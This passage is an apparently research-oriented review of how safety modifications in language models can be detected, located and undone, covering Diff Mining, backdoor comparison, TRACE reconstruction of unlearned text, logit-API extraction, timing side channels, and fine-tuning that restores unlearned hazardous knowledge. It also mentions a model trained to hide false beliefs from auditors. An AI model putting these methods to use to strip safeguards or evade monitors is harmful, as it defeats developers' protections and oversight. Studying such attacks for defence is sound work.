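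Minder and colleagues' main point is that these cases are unusually easy. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. They suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss a little by making cake-related words more likely in every context. To test this, they substituted the original model's values for the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the average difference between the two models. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tried, and predictions on ordinary text got better in two of them.

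If overfitting causes the trace, more varied training data should weaken it, and it did. Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into a set of 40,000 documents of invented facts. One part web text to ten parts invented facts clearly weakened the trace. With equal parts, the average grade for the guesses was no higher than the grade for naming the general topic. In a small Llama model, the smallest amount of web text reduced the trace to the baseline, but the model also learned the invented facts less well. The other two models showed a milder form of this trade-off.

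None of the 33 models had a safety modification. Unlearning resembles these experiments in using a narrow forget set, but most unlearning methods also train on a retain set, which is a form of dilution. Refusal training is usually part of much broader chat training. Both should therefore leave fainter traces than the 33 models did, but dilution doesn't guarantee that the trace will vanish. RMU also trains on ordinary text, and Chen, Pal and colleagues could still detect its use from activations on unrelated questions.

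### Diff Mining

Comparing activations requires the weights of both versions. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare only the logits. For a token $v$ after a text $x$, the logit difference is

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{original}}(x)$$

where $\ell^v$ is the logit that each version gives to $v$. A positive value means that fine-tuning raised the token's score. The two versions must divide text into tokens in the same way, or there is nothing to subtract.

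Log probabilities serve equally well for ranking the tokens. With $Z(x)$ for the sum of exponentials in the softmax,

$$\log p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(v \mid x) - \log p_{\text{original}}(v \mid x) = \Delta^v(x) - \log\frac{Z_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)}{Z_{\text{original}}(x)}$$

and the last term is the same for every token at a given position.

Logarithms make the method sensitive to changes that someone reading the model's output would not notice. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "whale" after an unrelated sentence from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, and that of "the" from 40% to 44%. The log probability of "whale" rises by 2.3 and that of "the" by 0.1, so the method ranks "whale" far higher. A plain difference in probabilities, like the one in the 2019 differential score, would rank "the" first.

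A large increase at one position may be a fluke. Kocher and colleagues therefore run both versions over a collection of web text, record which tokens' logits rose most at each position, and count how often each token is recorded. A token that gains across unrelated texts, such as recipes, football reports and tax advice, probably reflects the fine-tuning. In a model trained on false facts about baking, the logit for "cake" rose at 29,862 of 30,000 positions, by 2.94 on average. That increase multiplies the token's odds relative to a token with an unchanged logit by about 19. The logit for "Applied", a token less related to baking, rose at 20,179 positions, by 0.67 on average.

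A variant groups tokens that tend to gain in the same places. For a model trained on baking and computer code, one group contained English and Chinese tokens about professional baking. Another was mostly about scripts and code but also included "Cake". A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents.

Kocher and colleagues repeated the dilution test on one family of models built on Qwen3 1.7B and trained on the baking documents. The mixtures ranged from no ordinary data to two parts ordinary data for each part baking data. Over the whole range, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the activation method, and GPT-5 was better at guessing what the models had been trained on when it used Diff Mining's results. They published these results as curves, without exact figures. Dilution can therefore defeat one kind of comparison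 and still leave enough evidence for another to work. The 2019 study had already found that adding harmless data between two versions did not reliably hide specific phrases from the sensitive data.

Ordinary data can also add its own signature. Diff Mining surfaced pornographic vocabulary in many of the diluted models. Kocher and colleagues suggest that the web text contained such language, or that further training on that text undid some of the original model's restraint. An auditor who knew nothing about the training might misjudge its purpose.

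The most realistic test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had built for an auditing exercise. They had trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models (the programs that score a model's answers in training) prefer, then trained it further to conceal them. Diff Mining found tokens related to more than a third of the 52. "Chocolate" and "Kotlin" (a programming language) were both high on its list. One of the false beliefs was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even when it is unsuitable, and another mentioned Kotlin.

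The words the method found depended on the text used. On multilingual text, it found many words for colours, which match a belief about Spanish answers that mention a colour. On school mathematics problems, it found "odds", which matches a belief about how to write probabilities.

This is an impressive result for a method that asks the model no questions, but Kocher and colleagues could match the tokens against a list of the 52 beliefs. Without that list, an auditor would see "chocolate" and "aluminum" among digits and words like "for" and "with". The auditor could tell roughly where to look, but would still have to question the model to find out what it believes about chocolate.

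Kocher and colleagues did not test a safety modification either. Diff Mining also counts only tokens that have become more likely, while unlearning mainly makes text less likely. Their closest experiment to suppression used a model trained to hide the word "smile" in the guessing game. Diff Mining surfaced "selfies", "photographers" and "photos", which would be useful clues. But the same training taught the model to give hints about the word, which may be why those tokens became more likely, and unlearning involves no such training.

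Customers of commercial services would find the method hard to use because they get at most 20 log probabilities per position. The "whale" in the example would never appear in either version's list. Kocher and colleagues raise the possibility that some patterns would survive in such short lists.

### Comparisons that did involve safety training

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) provide one small piece of evidence about refusals. They study backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on. One backdoor made a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model comply with harmful requests. For comparison, they gave a control model with no backdoor extra training to always refuse the same prompts.

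When Diff Mining was used to compare the fully fine-tuned control with the original model, it ranked at least one of 15 refusal words (such as "sorry", "illegal" and "harmful") among its top 100 tokens. A random ordering of the roughly 72,600 tokens would do this about 2% of the time. The result suggests that refusal training can show up in the logits on unrelated text. But an auditor could easily misread this sign, because the results for both the backdoored model and the harmless control pointed to refusal.

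Petrowitsch and colleagues found that Diff Mining did as well as any other method on the backdoors themselves, except where training had removed a backdoor's trace on ordinary text. In those cases Diff Mining mostly failed, but comparing the weights still worked.

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) tested the weight comparison on published models with safety modifications. Its method finds the directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights most, and flags a conversation if the model's activations line up with one of them to an unusual degree. The method addresses coverage one conversation at a time, whereas Diff Mining is meant to characterise the modification as a whole.

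The table shows how often it flagged conversations about the forgotten material, and how often it raised a false alarm on ordinary conversations.

| Modified model | What the modification covers | Flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr with RMU | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | 36.2% | 0.74% |
| Circuit breakers | Harmful content in general | 95.4% | 0.90% |
| "Who's Harry Potter" | The Harry Potter books | 91.0% | 1.79% |

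Circuit breakers, a method related to RMU, divert the model's internal representations when it starts to produce harmful content. The rate for RMU is much lower than the others, possibly because RMU edits only a few layers, which leaves fewer changed directions to watch.

The false alarm rates are low enough for the test to be useful in a search for rare prompts. In the earlier example, with 10 protected prompts among 10,000, the test would flag nine or ten of the protected prompts if the model used circuit breakers, along with about 90 unprotected prompts. With RMU, it would flag three or four protected prompts and about 74 unprotected ones. The test can flag only prompts that somebody types, so it would miss a protected subject that never comes up in the conversations.

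### Recovering the forgotten text

An attacker with both versions may be able to recover the unlearned text itself. *TRACE* (2026) presents an attack that compares a model before and after unlearning and tries to reconstruct the deleted examples without a list of candidates or any opening words.

In the main experiments, the researchers trained each model on a data set, then made it unlearn eight examples using one of six methods related to gradient ascent and NPO. They repeated this for ten groups of eight. When a Llama-2-7B model had unlearned questions and answers about TOFU's invented authors by gradient ascent, the attack reproduced 95% of the 80 examples word for word. With the other five methods, it reproduced between 90% and 96%. When the researchers ranked candidate texts by the original model's probabilities alone, they recovered 8% to 29%, so most of the attack's success came from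 comparing the two models. Unlearning more examples at once gave some protection, but the attack still recovered 71% of them exactly with groups of 128.

The attack works best when the attacker has the weights of both versions. *TRACE* also reports a trial in which the attacker saw only token probabilities from each version. The trial used NPO to make TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, unlearn news sentences. The table shows the share of sentences that the attack reproduced exactly, for models trained for four, five or six passes through the data before unlearning.

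| Passes over the data before unlearning | With both sets of weights | With probabilities only |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 51.25% | 27.5% |
| 5 | 76.25% | 55% |
| 6 | 83.75% | 57.5% |

Losing access to the weights roughly halved the success rate after four passes and reduced it by a smaller proportion after five or six. Even with probabilities only, the attack had more information than commercial services provide, because it considered every token in the vocabulary and those services return at most 20.

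The number of passes over the target text matters more than the modest range in the table suggests. All the models in *TRACE* were trained on that text several times, five by default, shortly before unlearning it. Two extra passes doubled the success of the attack that used probabilities. A large language model is typically trained on a document only once, so the attacks may work less well on it. The models were also small, with 13 billion parameters at most, and larger models could be more vulnerable. The attacks mostly recovered more text from the larger models tested, which *TRACE* attributes to better memorisation.

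The attack did not recover anything dangerous either. The experiments on WMDP, a benchmark for hazardous knowledge, used its collection of harmless biology texts. The tests also looked for exact sentences, which an attacker would not need to recover to undo a safety modification. A developer who removes knowledge of pathogens cares about what the model can explain, and none of these tests measured that.

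Retraining from scratch was by far the best protection. When the researchers compared the original TinyLlama with a version retrained without the target sentences, four passes each, the attack reproduced 5% of those sentences exactly, against 51.25% after NPO. So most of what the attack recovers comes from approximate unlearning lowering the probability of particular texts. The remaining 5% fits what Chen, Zhang and colleagues found for classifiers, where even exact unlearning leaked some information to an attacker who had both versions.

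Because retraining is seldom practical for developers, *TRACE* also tests defences that need less computation. The researchers measured success by an overlap score, the share of the original words that appear in the reconstruction in the right order. They measured forgetting by the unlearned model's perplexity on the forget set.

Adding random noise to the updates during unlearning cut the overlap on TinyLlama from 0.875 to 0.406. It also lowered the perplexity from 20.2 to 16.3, which means that the model had forgotten less. This forgetting was probably incomplete, because the researchers normally stopped unlearning where perplexity came closest to that of a retrained model. A higher perplexity isn't always better, though, because forgetting too much makes the text stand out.

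Discarding the smallest parts of each update was worse on both measures. With 99% of each update discarded, the overlap was still 0.818, and the perplexity had dropped to 2.3, so almost nothing had been unlearned. Further training on retained text after unlearning reduced the overlap somewhat, and using more text reduced it further.

Ordinary compression didn't help either. After the researchers reduced an unlearned Llama-2-7B model to 4 bits per weight, the attack still reproduced 95% of the examples exactly, the same share as before compression. Removing half the weights lowered the overlap from 0.958 to 0.639, but it also lowered the perplexity of the forgotten text from 16.1 to 5.1, a sign that the unlearning had been partly undone. These trials tested only simple defences, and developers have other ways to make a modification harder to detect, though each has drawbacks.

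### Who holds both versions

The most obvious pairs are open-weight models and their fine-tuned versions, because anyone can download both. In July 2025, Zhong and Raghunathan counted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 7B and more than 1,000 of Qwen 2.5 7B on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The reference doesn't have to be the immediate predecessor. When Minder and colleagues instead compared their models with the version from before any chat training, GPT-5 guessed the purpose of the later, narrow training about as well.

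These public pairs are of limited use for attacking safety modifications. If the earlier version has the dangerous knowledge and no safeguard, an attacker can simply use that version, although comparing the two might still reveal what the developer considered dangerous. The comparison would matter more if the protected model were much more capable than its public predecessor. But the two would then differ by a whole programme of training, and Minder and colleagues found that comparing models revealed little or nothing when the training between them was broad. A developer can also apply a safeguard before publishing any weights, which leaves outsiders with no earlier version to compare against.

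*TRACE* is most worrying when a model has been modified to protect someone's privacy. An attacker who holds the original model may not know which of its millions of training texts that person asked to have removed, and comparing the two versions narrows that down.

While the provider of a remote service offers the old and new versions side by side, a customer can send any prompt to both. After the provider retires the old version, only its saved responses remain, and they cover just the prompts already sent. They might be enough to check a fixed list of questions, but they would not support a search like the ones in the 2019 study and *TRACE*, which keep testing new phrases on both versions.

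Models that run on people's own devices are harder to withdraw. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues give the example of predictive keyboards on phones, where some users are slow to install an update and others may have copied the old model.

Developers keep earlier snapshots so that they can reverse a bad update, trace a fault or satisfy an auditor. *TRACE* lists engineers, platform operators and auditors among the people who might legitimately hold both versions. It also includes participants in federated learning, who train a shared model without pooling their data. If one participant's deletion request is the only change between two successive versions, the other participants will have the model from both before and after the deletion.

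## What a deployed service reveals, and what withholding scores achieves

Most people never have a model's weights or a second copy of the model. They use it through a service, and the provider decides which scores customers see alongside the text. Providers have restricted scores more since 2023, partly because researchers showed how much information the scores revealed.

### What returned scores gave away

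OpenAI's customers could once get log probabilities for the words of their own prompt as well as for the reply. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI removed that combination in 2023, leaving customers with scores only for text the model generates. Measuring a model's loss on a suspected forgotten question, as in the tests in earlier sections, requires the probability of text the tester chose, which the removed feature supplied.

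In March 2024, two groups independently showed that the remaining scores still disclosed a good deal. Their argument starts from the last step of a language model, which multiplies a vector $h$ of $d$ internal numbers by a matrix $W$ to produce one logit for each of the $v$ tokens in the vocabulary:

$$z = Wh$$

The vocabulary is much larger than $d$; a model might have 100,000 tokens and a $d$ of 4,096. Every list of 100,000 logits is a weighted sum of the same 4,096 columns of $W$, so the logits can vary in only 4,096 independent ways. Someone who collects complete logits for enough prompts will find that each new list is a weighted sum of earlier ones. Carlini and colleagues tried this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a $d$ of 2,048, and the number of independent directions stopped growing at about 2,048. The same logits also reveal $W$, up to an unknown linear transformation.

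Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned complete logits. Many services, however, offer logit bias, which lets customers add a chosen amount to the logits of selected tokens. Developers use it to block or favour particular words. A customer could also use it to lift an unlikely token into the short list of visible scores, then correct its score for the amount added. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues recovered the final matrix of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than 20 dollars. They also found $d$ for two versions of GPT-3.5, for about 200 and 800 dollars. OpenAI confirmed both values of $d$ but asked the team not to publish them. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated $d$ at about 4,096 for another version.

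The final matrix is a small part of a model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, and no immediate practical consequence of learning this matrix. The matrix doesn't show which questions a developer has trained the model to refuse.

Finlayson and colleagues put the same mathematics to a use closer to this subject. They call the set of all outputs a model can produce its image, and they found that the image identifies a model very precisely. A complete output from one training checkpoint of Pythia-70M, a very small model, fitted that checkpoint's image and no other they tried, including those of the checkpoints just before and after it. They therefore propose reading a provider's updates from changes in the scores:

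| What an observer sees | Suggested interpretation |
|---|---|
| Same logits, same image | No update |
| Different logits, same image | A new hidden prompt, or fine-tuning of only part of the model |
| Image changed in a few directions | An update through a small adapter (LoRA) |
| Image changed altogether | Full fine-tuning |

The third row is only a proposal, because they had no efficient way to test for it, and it covers only adapters attached to the final matrix. The second row is the most relevant to safety modifications. RMU, which scrambles activations on hazardous text, edits a few earlier layers but not the final matrix, so it would look the same as a new line in the system prompt. The scores might reveal roughly how a provider had changed a model, but not what the change was about.

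More recent work suggests that even short lists of scores contain information that the answer lacks. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters and asked them to say in one word whether a certain object was present. They then trained simple classifiers to guess other facts about the image from the logits for that word. The logits for "yes" and "no" mainly revealed things that affect the answer, such as whether the image was blurred. With more logits, the classifiers could reliably tell the object's size and material, which the question had not mentioned, and could tell something about the other objects. When the researchers simulated a customer who sees only the top 20 logits, the classifiers still beat chance.

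Scores might therefore also show when a model has internally recognised a protected input, but Fedzechkina and colleagues did not test that. They trained their classifiers on thousands of labelled examples, which an outsider looking for an unknown safeguard does not have.

### How providers responded

OpenAI and Google both changed their services after Carlini and colleagues reported the attack. One defence the researchers suggested was to forbid customers from using logit bias and log probabilities in the same request. To show how much that helps, the next table gives the average number of requests needed to recover one token's logit, and the precision achieved, when the customer can use logit bias.

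| Scores returned | Requests per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 log probabilities | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Top log probability only | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| None (best method) | 3.7 | 18.0 |

For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, recovering one complete set of logits takes about 25,000 requests if the service returns the top five scores and about 370,000 if it returns none. Withholding the scores therefore multiplies the number of requests by about 15, but it doesn't prevent recovery, because the customer can still see which token ranks first as the bias changes.

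Finlayson and colleagues point out that attackers can reduce the number of extra requests. Once somebody has mapped a model's image, the number of requests for each further set of logits grows with $d$ instead of with the vocabulary size, which is about 24 times larger in the example above. Whoever maps the image can also publish it for others to reuse. Removing logit bias would have been more effective, since nobody then knew how to recover complete outputs without it, but developers use the feature for legitimate purposes.

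They would rather providers kept the scores available, arguing that knowing $d$ doesn't let a competitor copy the model and that customers can use the scores to check whether a provider has quietly changed what it serves. The second argument has some force, because the log-probability test that Chauvin and colleagues ran on 189 endpoints works only where a provider returns scores. Withholding them to prevent model theft would also stop auditors from running that test.

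### Who returns scores in late 2026

OpenAI's newest models mostly don't return log probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove requests for them unless reasoning is switched off. Customers can switch it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so those two return only text. The rule matches the error messages that users quoted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the general reference for the interface, still lists log probabilities as an optional output, so customers have to check the guide for their model.

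The guide gives no reason for the restriction. Two sampling settings, temperature and top-p, are unavailable under the same condition, so the restriction may have had little to do with security.

Other providers still vary in what they return. Anthropic's compatibility layer returns no scores, while some hosts of open-weight models return short lists of them, as Google did at least in 2025. Google's later models may differ.

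### Altered scores and unaltered answers

A provider could also keep returning scores but falsify them. MemGuard, a 2019 defence for classifiers, does this to stop membership inference, in which an attacker works out which examples were in the training data. It adjusts the reported probabilities so that training examples no longer stand out, but it keeps the most likely label the same, so customers who use only the label are unaffected.

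Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, got round it by ignoring the scores. Their idea is easiest to see in logistic regression, a simple classifier with weights $w$ and an offset $b$. Its confidence in the positive label is $h(x) = \sigma(w^\top x + b)$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The distance from an input $x$ to the boundary where the label flips is, apart from its sign,

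$$\frac{w^\top x + b}{\lVert w \rVert} = \frac{\sigma^{-1}(h(x))}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

The distance and the confidence therefore carry the same information. A tester who can't see the confidence can estimate the distance by adding random noise to the input many times and counting how often the label stays the same. Training examples tend to lie further from the boundary, so their labels change less often. Neural networks have no such exact formula, but the researchers expected the relationship to hold approximately, and their results support this.

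The table gives the accuracy of three tests on four small neural networks. Half of the examples came from the training data, so guessing would score 50%. The simplest test treats an example as training data if the classifier labels it correctly. The noise test used 10,000 queries.

| Data | Correct label means member | Test using scores, no defence | Same test against MemGuard | Noise test, with or without MemGuard |
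|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (hospital records) | 73.9% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 67.1% | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Location (places visited) | 72.1% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |
| Adult (census records) | 58.7% | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% |

MemGuard reduced the score-based test to 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, but had no effect on the noise test. The 50% figures should have raised suspicion, because anyone who receives scores also receives the label, and the label alone was enough for 73.9% accuracy on the Texas data. The score-based test did worse despite having more information, so it was a bad test. Choquette-Choo and colleagues explain that the earlier evaluation had tuned it on models without MemGuard.

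Their own method isn't uniformly impressive either. On the census data, 10,000 queries did no better than checking whether the label was correct. The four networks were also heavily overfitted. The simplest test's accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{accuracy on training data} - \text{accuracy on new data}}{2}$$

so 73.9% implies that the Texas network did 48 percentage points better on its training data than on new records. Few deployed language models would show anything like that gap.

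MemGuard, or simply returning no scores, makes a difference by increasing the number of queries an attacker needs. A test that uses scores can work with one query per example. On a set of small photographs, Choquette-Choo and colleagues needed about 2,500 queries per image, costing roughly 25 cents, to match such a test using only labels. With fewer than 100 queries, they still beat the simplest test by four percentage points. They doubt that limiting queries would help much, because an attacker can open several accounts.

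In their work on deletion, Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that their before-and-after comparison did little better than chance when the model returned only labels. But they had designed the comparison for scores, and a test designed for labels might recover some of the lost performance.

The same reasoning applies to counting words in a language model's repeated replies instead of labels from these classifiers. Suppose a modification lowers the probability of a certain first word from 2% to 1%. If the word is on the visible list, a customer with log probabilities can see the change, apart from measurement noise, with one request to each version. A customer with only text would need around 1,200 replies from each version for the expected difference in counts to reach two standard errors. Repeating that for 10,000 prompts would take about 12 million replies from each version.

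If the modification instead lowers the word's probability from 90% to 5%, an attacker can usually detect it by comparing ten replies from each version. Withholding scores therefore makes small shifts in probability much harder to find, but it doesn't hide changes that users can read in the answer. Most safeguards that refuse requests produce changes of that kind.

### What text alone shows

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message when it was about to write the name "David Mayer". They tried other names and found several that had the same effect, including that of an Australian mayor who had earlier threatened to sue over false statements by the chatbot. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and ChatGPT could soon write the name.

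A model trained to refuse usually does so in a complete sentence, so the abrupt stop suggested a separate filter on the output. Without scores or a second version of the model, users learned that a safeguard existed, roughly what kind it was and some of what it covered. But they had to guess each name, and they couldn't tell how many they had missed. Nothing they learned gave them control over the filter.

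Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, turned this kind of search into an audit. Their program starts without a list of topics and searches for ones a model refuses to discuss. They tested it on Tulu-3-8B, an open model, so that they could check the results against its published safety training data. Within 1,000 prompts, it found 31 of 36 known topics. On a version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, it found refusals and stock answers consistent with political censorship. The method requires a service that lets the user write the beginning of the model's answer, and not every service does.

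These searches largely avoid the false alarms that are common in statistical tests when protected prompts are rare, because a refusal is easy to see and repeating the prompt will usually confirm it. The hard part is thinking of the right prompts. Even with a published answer key, the program missed five topics, and an auditor of a commercial model has no key to count the misses against. A search for refusals would also miss a subject that a developer had removed by unlearning, since the model would answer with errors or gibberish.

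In *Peering Behind the Shield*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) also used a system's replies alone to identify which openly available guardrail model (a separate program that screens inputs or outputs) it uses.

### Timing and traffic

Users can also measure how long a service takes to answer. When the amount of computation depends on the input, the running time can reveal something about that computation. This kind of leak is called a side channel because the information escapes through something other than the intended output.

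The best-studied example comes from caching. A model computes intermediate values for every token in a prompt, and many providers keep these values for a while in a KV cache. If another prompt begins with the same words, the server reuses the stored values and the first token of the reply arrives sooner. Where customers share a cache, one customer can tell from the delay whether another has recently sent a prompt with a particular beginning.

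Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, compiled results from three earlier attacks. One recovered other users' inputs with an average success rate of 99%, using 148 to 306 requests per token. Another reached 89% with about 113 requests per token. The third attack's success rate ranged from 43% to 100% across 13 areas of law. These attacks need only ordinary access to the service.

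The simplest defence gives each customer a separate cache. This slows responses more when customers' prompts overlap more. In three collections of prompts that Chu and colleagues examined, the share of cached material that one user could reuse from another was 9%, 25% and 63%. They found that separate caches lengthened the wait for the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% on a model with 13 billion parameters and by 8.3% to 38.9% on one with 70 billion. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) reports an increase of about 45% in the median wait on a 14-billion-parameter model under moderate load, and larger increases on smaller models under heavier load.

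Both groups propose alternatives with less overhead than separate caches. Chu and colleagues' SafeKV keeps every new cache entry private until a series of detectors classifies it as non-sensitive. They report that SafeKV adds up to 40.58% less delay than separate caches and achieves up to 2.66 times the throughput. Yan and Zhang object that a single mistake by the detectors exposes the private text completely. SafeKV monitors for suspicious reuse and can make an entry private again, but only after the entry has been shared.

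Mirage, their own defence, keeps the cache shared and hides the time it saves. It counts how many different continuations a customer tries after the same sensitive opening, since an attacker has to guess many and an ordinary user seldom does. In the main configuration, the second new guess in quick succession triggers a delay. If the first token is ready after $t$ seconds and a slow uncached reply would take $\tau$ seconds, Mirage holds back every token of the reply by

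$$\Delta = \max(0, \tau - t)$$

Delaying only the first token would reveal the delay, because later tokens would pile up behind it and arrive in a burst. Yan and Zhang report that Mirage reduced all three attacks they tried to nearly the level of random guessing, with up to 1.6 times the throughput of separate caches. The comparisons come from each system's designers, and the largest gains are from their best cases.

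Speculative decoding creates a related leak. To save time, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. The service sends more text at once when more of the draft was right, and the draft's accuracy depends on the text. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei et al., 2024) showed that someone watching the encrypted traffic could use this pattern to recognise which of a known set of prompts a user had sent. A service can weaken the signal by padding its packets or sending tokens in larger groups, but padding adds traffic and larger groups make the text appear less smoothly.

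All of these attacks target other people's text rather than the set of inputs a safeguard covers. They come closest to revealing those inputs when they recover a system prompt, because some developers write safety rules there. Yan and Zhang list system prompts among the secrets at risk. A safeguard that exists only in the model's weights leaves no such text in the cache.

Filters that run alongside a model can directly affect the timing of its replies. The GPT-5.6 section of OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that classifiers for misuse in cybersecurity and biology check the output as the model generates it, and that some replies pause for several seconds during these checks. A customer could notice such a pause but would learn little from it about what the classifiers cover, because OpenAI says the safeguards sometimes intervene in legitimate work, and a busy server or a slow connection can also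 interrupt a reply. OpenAI has already disclosed that the classifiers exist and which two subjects they deal with, so the pause could at most help to show where their boundaries lie.

The same guide describes a monitor for misaligned behaviour in GPT-6 Astra that runs asynchronously, so the model doesn't wait for it. Such a monitor should add no delay that customers could measure. But it can flag a problem only after some of the text has been sent, whereas a classifier that delays the reply can block harmful text before anyone reads it.

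## Whether finding a modification helps to remove it

Removing a safeguard, rather than bypassing it for a single answer, requires altering the model itself. To do this, an attacker needs either the weights or access to a fine-tuning service, in which a provider trains a separate copy of its model on a customer's data. The provider can screen the data, repair the copy afterwards or withdraw it. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench* that defences applied during or after fine-tuning depend on this kind of central control. Once developers publish the weights, they have only the protection they built in beforehand.

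### Recovery without a map

The best-known evidence that attackers can remove a modification without first finding it comes from *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. Łucki, Wei and colleagues attacked three protected versions of Zephyr-7B with access to the weights. One version used RMU, one used NPO, and one was trained to refuse questions on the same hazardous subjects. The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with the biology questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%.

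| State of the model | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before protection | 64.4% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| Protected | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After slight further training on harmless material | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| With activations altered while the model runs | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| With specially optimised text added to the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

The further training closed about 92% of the gap between the protected and original scores for RMU, 66% for NPO and 80% for refusal training. It lowered the score on a test of general knowledge by less than two points. More training of the same kind restored the original score in all three models.

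In this study, only the further training removed the safeguards. Altering the activations or adding text bypassed them without changing the weights. The researchers used material about the hazardous subject to prepare both bypasses, so those attacks, unlike the further training, relied on knowing what the safeguards covered.

The harmless material was closer to the subject than "unrelated" suggests, though. It came from the retain set, which can include general biology, so whoever chose it may have used some knowledge of what the developer had protected. A 2026 replication avoided this problem by training on material that had nothing to do with biology. It covered six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The RMU version's score on the same questions rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, compared with 73.2% for the original model, which again closes about 92% of the gap.

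Scores also rose for the other five methods, but not all of these increases are good evidence. The version unlearned by gradient difference also improved from 25% to 55% on general knowledge, so the training probably repaired a badly damaged model. Two versions unlearned with NPO or a variant of it wrote incoherent text whatever the question, so their higher multiple-choice scores are hard to interpret. One method gained only about five points.

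The replication also checked whether the models could explain their answers. After a separate attack on the activations of two RMU-type models, the models' reasoning supported only 40% to 47% of the newly correct answers. Some of this incoherence existed before the attack, since the reasoning supported only 60% to 63% of the answers that had been correct all along. Recovered accuracy on a multiple-choice test therefore overstates how much usable knowledge an attacker regains.

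### Suppression and erasure

Suppression stops a model from expressing knowledge that remains in its weights, whereas erasure removes the knowledge. If a model regains knowledge of hazardous biology after training on text that contains no hazardous biology, the text can't have taught it the missing facts. The simplest explanation is that the weights still held them.

Another possible explanation is that a model rebuilds a dangerous capability by recombining harmless knowledge it has kept, which Barez and colleagues warn may happen. But this would not explain why RMU's score returned to its original level when researchers changed only the activations. Łucki and colleagues also traced the drop in scores to between 0.9% and 2.4% of each model's weights. Deleting those weights raised the score by at least 10 points, which is hard to explain if unlearning had removed the knowledge.

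Researchers can directly inspect the knowledge stored in very small networks. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to recognise simple logical rules, made them forget one rule, and then tried to restore it. They compared unlearning by gradient ascent with the task-vector method, which subtracts the weight changes that strengthen a skill, and distillation, which trains a student network to imitate the original on everything except the rule to be forgotten.

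The table shows the median number of passes through the training data that networks needed to recognise at least 80% of the forgotten cases. The median excludes networks that never reached 80%. Each attempt ended after 60 passes.

| Unlearning method | Training on the forgotten rule | Training on other rules | Never recovered from other rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 37 | 54% |
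| Task vector | 10 | 14 | 17% |
| Distillation | 17 | – | 100% |

After gradient ascent or the task-vector method, the weights that encoded the rule still pointed in almost exactly their original direction. Training on other rules then moved them almost entirely along the line between their unlearned and original values. The measure doesn't distinguish moving back from moving further away, but the rule's return suggests that they moved back. The distilled networks never recovered the rule when trained on other rules. Even when Kodama and colleagues trained them on the complete original data, including the forgotten rule, they didn't recover it within 60 passes.

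This looks like erasure, though a network with two layers and a few rules is much simpler than a language model. Distillation is also closer to retraining than to a targeted edit, so it loses much of the compute saving that makes approximate unlearning attractive.

A secret can remain in a model even when further training fails to recover it. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes edits that made a model stop producing a memorised secret. Training on background text from the same domain did not bring the secret back. Training on the secret itself restored it within one to three steps, but an attacker could only do this if they already had the secret. A probe of the model's internals could detect the secret throughout. A single secret may therefore be safer from training on other text than a broad body of knowledge such as biology.

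Output statistics alone can't show whether a safeguard suppresses knowledge or erases it. Łucki and colleagues note that earlier tests of RMU using only a model's outputs failed to recover the knowledge, which made the unlearning look more thorough than it was.

For open-weight models, the evidence suggests that a safeguard's durability matters more than whether anyone can detect it. If the safeguard only suppresses knowledge, hiding its signature won't protect the model, because an attacker can start training without looking for it, as TokenBuncher assumes. If the developer has erased the knowledge, an attacker may easily notice the gap but would still have to get the missing information from other sources.

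### What location could add

An attacker still has to choose a model, and a model that has unlearned a subject can look like one that never learned it. Someone comparing several open models might not know which of them has knowledge to recover. Finding the protected subject would show which models might be worth attacking and what to ask after each attempt to check whether it worked.

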